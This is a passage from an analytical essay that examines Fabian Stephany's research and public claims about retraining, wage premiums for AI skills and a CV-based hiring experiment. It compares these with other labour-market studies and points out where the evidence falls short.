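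Stephany thinks smaller firms hold back from using AI partly because they overestimate the cost of running a system in-house, though he gave no figures. He also said that many employees use AI secretly because their managers have not told them what is allowed. He recommends that management provide an approved tool and explain which tasks it is for. Sibal cited UNESCO's survey of people who work in the judiciary, in which 44% said they used AI every day but only 9% had received any guidance or training from their institution. Sibal also mentioned a judge in Colombia who had used ChatGPT in deciding whether a child should get disability benefits.

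Guidance from employers on using AI is the most practical of Stephany's proposals, because a firm can write rules and choose a tool without waiting for new laws or data. Clear rules help both the employees who take risks with AI and those who are afraid to use it. But guidance does little for people who have lost their jobs. The personalised training he favoured in his 2023 blog post, "ideally carried out within firms", has the same limit, since the workers who most need a new occupation may no longer have an employer to train them.

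### Does retraining work, and who takes the risk?

In their post for HIIG, Stephany and Teutloff give examples of what governments and firms are doing. The Netherlands offers guidance and training grants to workers over 45 in the technology sector, a Swedish network teaches digital skills to older adults, and companies such as Verizon and Citi run apprenticeships or in-house courses. The post gives no results for these schemes.

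Retraining's poor record is a serious problem for his case. In a June 2026 column carried by the Taipei Times, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that retraining had brought weak returns at best after the United States lost much of its manufacturing. She quoted Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who called retraining "one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention". Kinder's judgement is broad and comes without figures for particular programmes, so it does not show that every kind of training fails. Two Portuguese digital training programmes, UPSKILL and Young + Digital, recently had more specific difficulties. Relatively few participants obtained certificates, partly because of money problems and gaps in teaching support, and the skills taught did not always match what employers needed.

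Stephany's data could help with the last of these problems by showing which skills employers want. It would not help trainees with rent, poor teaching or a shortage of vacancies in their region.

Thorbecke's main fear is that "reskilling" will become an excuse that makes mass unemployment politically acceptable and blames the unemployed for it. She also criticises the staffing company Randstad's list of future skills, which combined AI fluency with human abilities such as emotional intelligence and ethical judgement. She called the human abilities "a list of desirable traits, not a transition plan". The two groups of skills Stephany recommends are very similar to Randstad's, so this criticism applies to him too. Her point about the slogan "learn to code" also applies to him, since software engineering is now among the jobs most exposed to AI.

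Like Stephany, Thorbecke wants real-time data on where AI is changing or destroying jobs. But she would also use it to guide other kinds of support, including insurance for people between jobs and public investment in care and education. She also wants workers to have a say in how employers use AI.

Stephany did not respond to her column, but the host of the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast asked him who was responsible for closing the skills gap. He said that "it cannot be only on the individual or only on the institutions", and that schools, universities and governments all have to play a part. His answer leaves open who pays for the training, what people live on while they study, and who bears the loss if the skill they chose is no longer in demand when they finish.

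*Closing the Digital Skill Gap* lists ways to share the cost of training, including tax deductions, joint public and private funding, and training grants funded by levies on employers. A tax deduction is worth little to someone with no income, while a levy can fund training for workers whose own employers would not pay for it. Stephany does not say which he prefers, although the paper notes that the workers most exposed to automation are the least likely to invest in training and often have limited access to it.

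## Should employers hire for AI skills instead of degrees?

Stephany wants employers to give more weight to what candidates can do and less to their formal qualifications. In his World Economic Forum article he wrote that AI skills "now outperform formal educational qualifications in immediate labour market returns", and that a short course can sometimes raise pay more than a degree. His research gives employers good reason to count AI skills in a candidate's favour. It does not show that these skills can replace a degree, because the vacancies he studied are often for specialist jobs where employers ask for both, and none of the jobs in his experiment required a bachelor's degree.

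### What British employers ask for

Skills-based hiring means choosing candidates by the skills they show, with less weight on formal degrees. Stephany and his co-authors expect it where workers are scarce, because a firm that drops a degree requirement has more people to choose from. During the pandemic, for example, the share of US job advertisements for intensive-care nurses that required a bachelor's degree fell from 35% in 2019 to 23% in 2020. During the 2008 financial crisis, when applicants were plentiful, more employers asked for degrees.

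In *Skills or Degree?*, Bone, González Ehlinger and Stephany looked for signs of skills-based hiring in about 11 million British vacancies from January 2018 to June 2024. They counted a vacancy as an AI job if it listed at least one of 157 AI skills. Between 2018 and 2023, AI jobs' share of all vacancies grew by 21%, while the share of AI jobs for which employers asked for formal education fell from 36% to about 31%.

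This is a modest fall, and employers hiring for AI jobs still ask for formal education far more often than others do. Over the whole period, about a third of AI vacancies specified it, compared with about 12% of other vacancies. The fall doesn't prove that any employer relaxed its rules. If AI jobs spread from research laboratories to marketing departments, the share of AI vacancies specifying formal education would drop even if every employer kept asking for the same qualifications. And if a shortage of workers caused the change, degree requirements could return once more people have AI skills.

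### Comparing the premiums

The three researchers estimated wage premiums from advertised pay, also taking account of broad occupation. Adverts asking for an AI skill offered 23% higher pay, compared with premiums of 8% for a bachelor's degree, 13% for a master's and 33% for a PhD. (The paper's summary gives 35% for a PhD, but that figure comes from a calculation that leaves out AI skills.) The text of Stephany's article gives the first three figures but omits the PhD premium, which is higher than the one for AI skills, so AI skills "outperform" formal qualifications only up to the master's level. Because the estimates come from an equation for the logarithm of pay, the exact premiums are somewhat larger, at about 26% for AI skills and 39% for a PhD.

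These premiums are a poor guide to choosing between a course and a degree. The average AI vacancy lists 15 or 16 skills, compared with about five for the average vacancy. The 23% premium is therefore for jobs that require many skills, and someone who adds one AI course to their CV, with or without a degree, will lack most of them.

The method probably also understates the value of degrees. It compares vacancies that ask for a degree with vacancies that state no educational requirement, but graduates may fill many of those too. Accounting for occupation also removes part of the benefit, because a degree often raises pay by getting someone into a better-paid occupation. Comparing pay between solicitors' jobs, for example, misses the much larger raise a clerk gets by earning a law degree and becoming a solicitor.

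The best evidence for Stephany's view comes from comparing pay within AI jobs. The usual rise in pay with each level of education almost disappears there, although small premiums for master's degrees and PhDs return once the researchers account for experience. Employers who want AI skills evidently pay well for them whether or not they mention a degree. But an employer that lists 15 specialised skills may attract graduates without mentioning a degree.

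The link with demand is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Occupations with more demand for AI skills have higher AI premiums and, on weaker evidence, lower degree premiums. Growth in demand over the previous two years had no detectable effect on either premium. The results therefore show differences between occupations, with little evidence that employers changed how they reward degrees.

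### American pay and benefits

Castaneda and colleagues found a stronger trend in the United States. Before ChatGPT's release, about 1–1.5% of vacancies asked for AI skills. By the end of 2025 the share was nearly 3.5%, and the wage premium had risen to almost 30%.

Large companies in the S&P 500 asked for AI skills most often, in about 7% of their vacancies by the end of 2025. The premium for these skills grew most at small and medium-sized firms, from 15–20% to nearly 30%. Castaneda and colleagues interpret this cautiously, because an AI specialist's job may differ more from other jobs at a small firm than at a large one.

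AI vacancies are also more likely than comparable vacancies to mention remote work, parental leave and an inclusive culture, but not paid leave or help with tuition fees. Stephany writes in his article that AI jobs are about twice as likely to include parental leave and three times as likely to offer remote work. These figures come from an earlier version of the study, with data up to 2024. In the newer version, the gap in remote work shrinks noticeably when the researchers account for occupation, since many computing jobs suit remote work whether or not they involve AI. He also calls the parental leave "generous", but the researchers recorded only whether an advertisement mentioned it.

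The benefits do not always come on top of higher pay. Since 2022, AI jobs that offer remote work have tended to carry a smaller wage premium at firms of every size, which suggests that some workers give up some pay for the flexibility.

An advertisement shows what an employer offers before anyone applies, and the successful candidate may negotiate a different salary. Most employers publish no salary figure, and the British pay estimates use 899,160 vacancies, less than a tenth of the full collection. Large firms may also leave out benefits because applicants take them for granted or can read about them on the company's website.

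### Technical skills and everyday use

The British list of 157 skills is mostly methods and software for building AI, such as random forests, speech recognition and TensorFlow. It includes a few skills that an ordinary office worker might use, such as ChatGPT, prompt engineering and AI copywriting. It also includes "Interactive Kiosk" and "Sorting Algorithm", which need not involve AI. Most of the vacancies date from before ChatGPT.

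The 23% premium is therefore mostly evidence about jobs such as machine-learning engineer. A salesperson who learns to use a chatbot to prepare for meetings has no reason to expect a similar premium. The American data extend to 2025 and use a longer list of 279 skills, but *Pay and Beyond* does not report a separate premium for everyday use of AI. Stephany now includes such use when he recommends AI skills to almost everyone, and his main evidence for this is the hiring experiment.

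### The experiment with invented CVs

In August and September 2025, Stephany and colleagues recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each participant saw a job description, then chose which candidate to interview from each of 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs. They made 22,195 choices in total.

The paper is inconsistent about where these recruiters lived. Its abstract lists the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany, but the main text mentions only the first two, as does the abstract of an earlier version by Stephany and colleagues, which described 1,700 recruiters. An annex lists 921 people in the UK, 729 in the US, 58 in Germany and 17 who did not answer. The final sample therefore included Germany, but 58 people are too few to support conclusions about German employers.

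The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer. A CV could have one of five versions:

- no AI skills
- AI skills that the candidate simply claimed
- a certificate from LinkedIn Learning
- a certificate from a university
- a certificate from a technology company, such as IBM

The last three are micro-credentials, meaning certificates for short courses on specific skills.

A CV with AI skills differed from its rival in more than one line. In the paper's example, the candidate mentions AI in her summary, in the entry for her current job and three times in her list of skills. The job description for the office assistant did not mention AI, but it favoured experience with modern software that improves efficiency, which may have helped candidates with AI skills.

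If two candidates are equally qualified, each has a 50% chance of an interview. AI skills raised that chance by about 8 to 15 percentage points. Software engineers gained the most. Their chance rose to about 60% if they only claimed the skills and to just over 70% if they had a LinkedIn certificate. For office assistants, it rose to 55–60%.

Graphic designers who only claimed AI skills gained almost nothing, while those with certificates reached roughly 55–62%. Many recruiters disliked AI in creative work. Of the written comments about designers that mentioned AI, 43.8% were negative and 49.0% positive. One recruiter avoided every designer whose application mentioned using AI, preferring someone who could do the job without it.

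Stephany's article says that candidates with AI skills were "8–15% more likely" to get an interview. This understates his result, which was a rise of 8–15 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 58% makes an interview 16% more likely, and a rise from 50% to 65% makes it 30% more likely.

### Can AI skills make up for age or a missing degree?

In some pairs, one candidate was about 60 and the other about 32. Without AI skills, the older candidate's chance of an interview was about 30% for designers, 35% for office assistants and 38% for software engineers. AI skills brought older office assistants and software engineers close to an even chance, and helped older designers least.

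Age may not be the only reason for the initial penalty. Stephany and colleagues gave older and younger candidates similar amounts of relevant experience, so in the printed example, a 61-year-old woman who graduated in 1990 lists no job before 2015. A recruiter might hesitate over the 25-year gap as much as over her age, and recent AI skills could be reassuring about the gap too.

In other pairs, one candidate had a bachelor's degree and the other had less education. For office assistants, the less educated candidate had a high school diploma and a vocational certificate. On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast, Stephany said the comparison was between people with and without a master's degree, but in the paper the degree is a bachelor's.

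This is where AI skills helped most. The paper reports its estimates as coefficients in a logistic model, which turn into probabilities as follows:

probability of an interview = 1 / (1 + e^−(constant + coefficient))

For less educated office assistants, the constant is −0.10. Without AI skills, the coefficient is 0 and the probability is 47.5%. Claiming AI skills has a coefficient of 0.93, which gives a probability of about 70%, and a university certificate has a coefficient of 1.02, which gives 71.5%. The table applies the same calculation to all three jobs, with the model's other variables at their reference values.

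| AI skills of the less educated candidate | Office assistant | Graphic designer | Software engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 35% | 22% |
| Claimed only | 70% | 45% | 40% |
| LinkedIn certificate | 62% | 42% | 36% |
| Company certificate | 64% | 48% | 35% |
| University certificate | 71.5% | 45% | 37% |

The figures are for one combination of conditions, not the average across all CVs. For older software engineers, for instance, the same method gives 22% without AI skills, whereas the paper's average is about 38%. Comparisons within a column are more reliable than the individual figures.

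In the table, less educated office assistants started only slightly behind, which may explain why AI skills had their strongest result in that job. In the two jobs where the missing degree appears to have mattered more, AI skills narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The job descriptions help explain this. The office assistant's job required only a high school diploma, and the other two accepted an associate's degree (usually two years of study in the US) or equivalent experience. A bachelor's degree was at most an advantage. The experiment therefore supports dropping degree requirements for jobs that people can do without a degree. It offers no evidence about jobs for which employers insist on a degree, where replacing one would matter most.

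### What certificates add

Recruiters cannot observe an applicant's ability directly, so they infer it from signals on a CV, such as a certificate. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal works because capable people can obtain it more easily than others. Anyone can type "prompt engineering" into a CV, but a degree takes years, so recruiters should trust a certificate more than an unsupported claim.

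Certificates mostly did not help candidates more than simply claiming AI skills. They added little for candidates without a disadvantage. For disadvantaged candidates, there are 18 comparisons between a certificate and an uncertified claim, covering three kinds of certificate, three jobs and two disadvantages. The certificate did worse in 11 of them, including all six that tested the LinkedIn certificate.

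The paper emphasizes the university certificate for less educated office assistants and says that it clearly outweighs an uncertified claim of AI skills. But the certificate's coefficient is only 0.09 higher, and both estimates have a standard error of 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Candidates who only claimed AI skills also described using them at work, which recruiters may value more than a course.

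Stephany gives certificates a larger role in public than the paper does. He wrote in his article that a recognised certificate made the effect "even stronger". On the podcast he said that the gains "often kick in" when people have certificates, and that AI skills alone shift the odds only slightly for a candidate without the degree. In the paper, however, AI skills alone accounted for most of the effect, so a job seeker who already uses AI well would do better to describe that on their CV before paying for a certificate.

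The recruiters also rated formal education above AI skills. Among them, 86% called years of relevant experience very or extremely valuable, 63% said the same of formal education, and 51% said so of relevant AI skills. Fewer gave that rating to micro-credentials, with 41% for those from universities and 36% for those from companies.

### Recruiters who use AI themselves

The value of AI skills also depends on the recruiter. Among recruiters who used AI daily or weekly, software engineers with AI skills had almost a 75% chance of an interview. Among those who used it monthly or less, candidates with AI skills had about a 50–55% chance across all three jobs. Recruiters who expected AI to change their industry greatly were even more inclined to choose candidates with AI skills.

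Stephany and colleagues conclude that recruiters who seldom use AI may undervalue AI skills, and they advise firms to train these recruiters. But enthusiasts may overvalue the skills. The experiment did not measure how well the candidates would do the job, so it can't show which group judges better. Two-thirds of the participants used AI at work at least weekly, and a sample with fewer regular users would probably have shown a smaller benefit from AI skills.

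### Applications to real employers

Unlike someone choosing between CVs in a survey, a real employer has to spend time on each interview and may invite both candidates or neither. Other researchers have therefore sent invented applications to real employers and counted the replies.

Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent 1,185 applications to British employers and randomly added advanced AI qualifications to some of them. Overall, the qualifications had no statistically significant effect on invitations to interview, though there were some gains in engineering and marketing. In marketing, 16% of applicants with AI qualifications received an invitation, compared with 7% of the others, according to the economics blog post *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026).

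The blog post advises against reading much into these gains, because a study that tests many groups will find some differences by chance. The registered plan, *Impact of AI Skills on Callback in Job Applications* (Danilov, Firpo and Niemann, 2021), listed marketing, human resources and finance but not engineering. The researchers also surveyed more than 700 people with hiring experience, who associated AI qualifications with better technical skills but weaker social skills. That could help explain why the qualifications did not help applicants more.

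This result does not refute Stephany's. The applications went out in 2021, before ChatGPT, and they were for entry-level jobs where employers had not asked for AI skills. With so few invitations in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

A second British experiment supports his view. Researchers at Anglia Ruskin University sent employers applications from invented 21-year-old graduates, some of whom mentioned in their cover letters that they had studied a module on AI in business. *AI knowledge gets your foot in the door* reports that these applicants were significantly more likely to get interviews, and for better-paid jobs. But every applicant had a good degree, so the experiment shows the benefit of adding AI knowledge to a degree and doesn't support hiring for AI skills instead of one.

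### Will the advantage last?

Like the wage premium, the advantage in interviews may shrink as more people learn AI skills. If both candidates in a pair list the same AI skills, each again has a 50% chance. Stephany and colleagues recognise that AI skills may become a standard requirement, and they call for research on how that would affect the value of these skills. Late adopters might still need the skills to avoid falling behind, but they can't expect to gain 8 to 15 points.

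Claims of AI skill may also become less believable, especially now that AI can write CVs. Cui, Dias and Ye studied a related case in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), where freelancers gained access to a tool that writes cover letters. The tool made letters better suited to each job and led to more replies from employers. But the researchers point out that employers may pay less attention to a well-tailored letter once they know anyone can produce one. The improvement in the letters held steady over time, but the effect on replies did not.

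Employers may come to care less about all signals of ability, including degrees and AI certificates. UX Tigers, a website on user experience, describes a study from UCLA's Anderson School of Management that covered 2.26 million freelance contracts. Clients gave less weight to skills, credentials and reputation in occupations more exposed to AI. If AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers, clients have less reason to pay for proof of ability.

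Employers who want to hire by skill can test candidates directly and rely less on signals. They could ask an applicant for an office job to automate a short report with AI and then find the errors in it. This takes more effort than reading a CV, but it works equally well for candidates with and without degrees, and it is still useful when every applicant claims to know AI.
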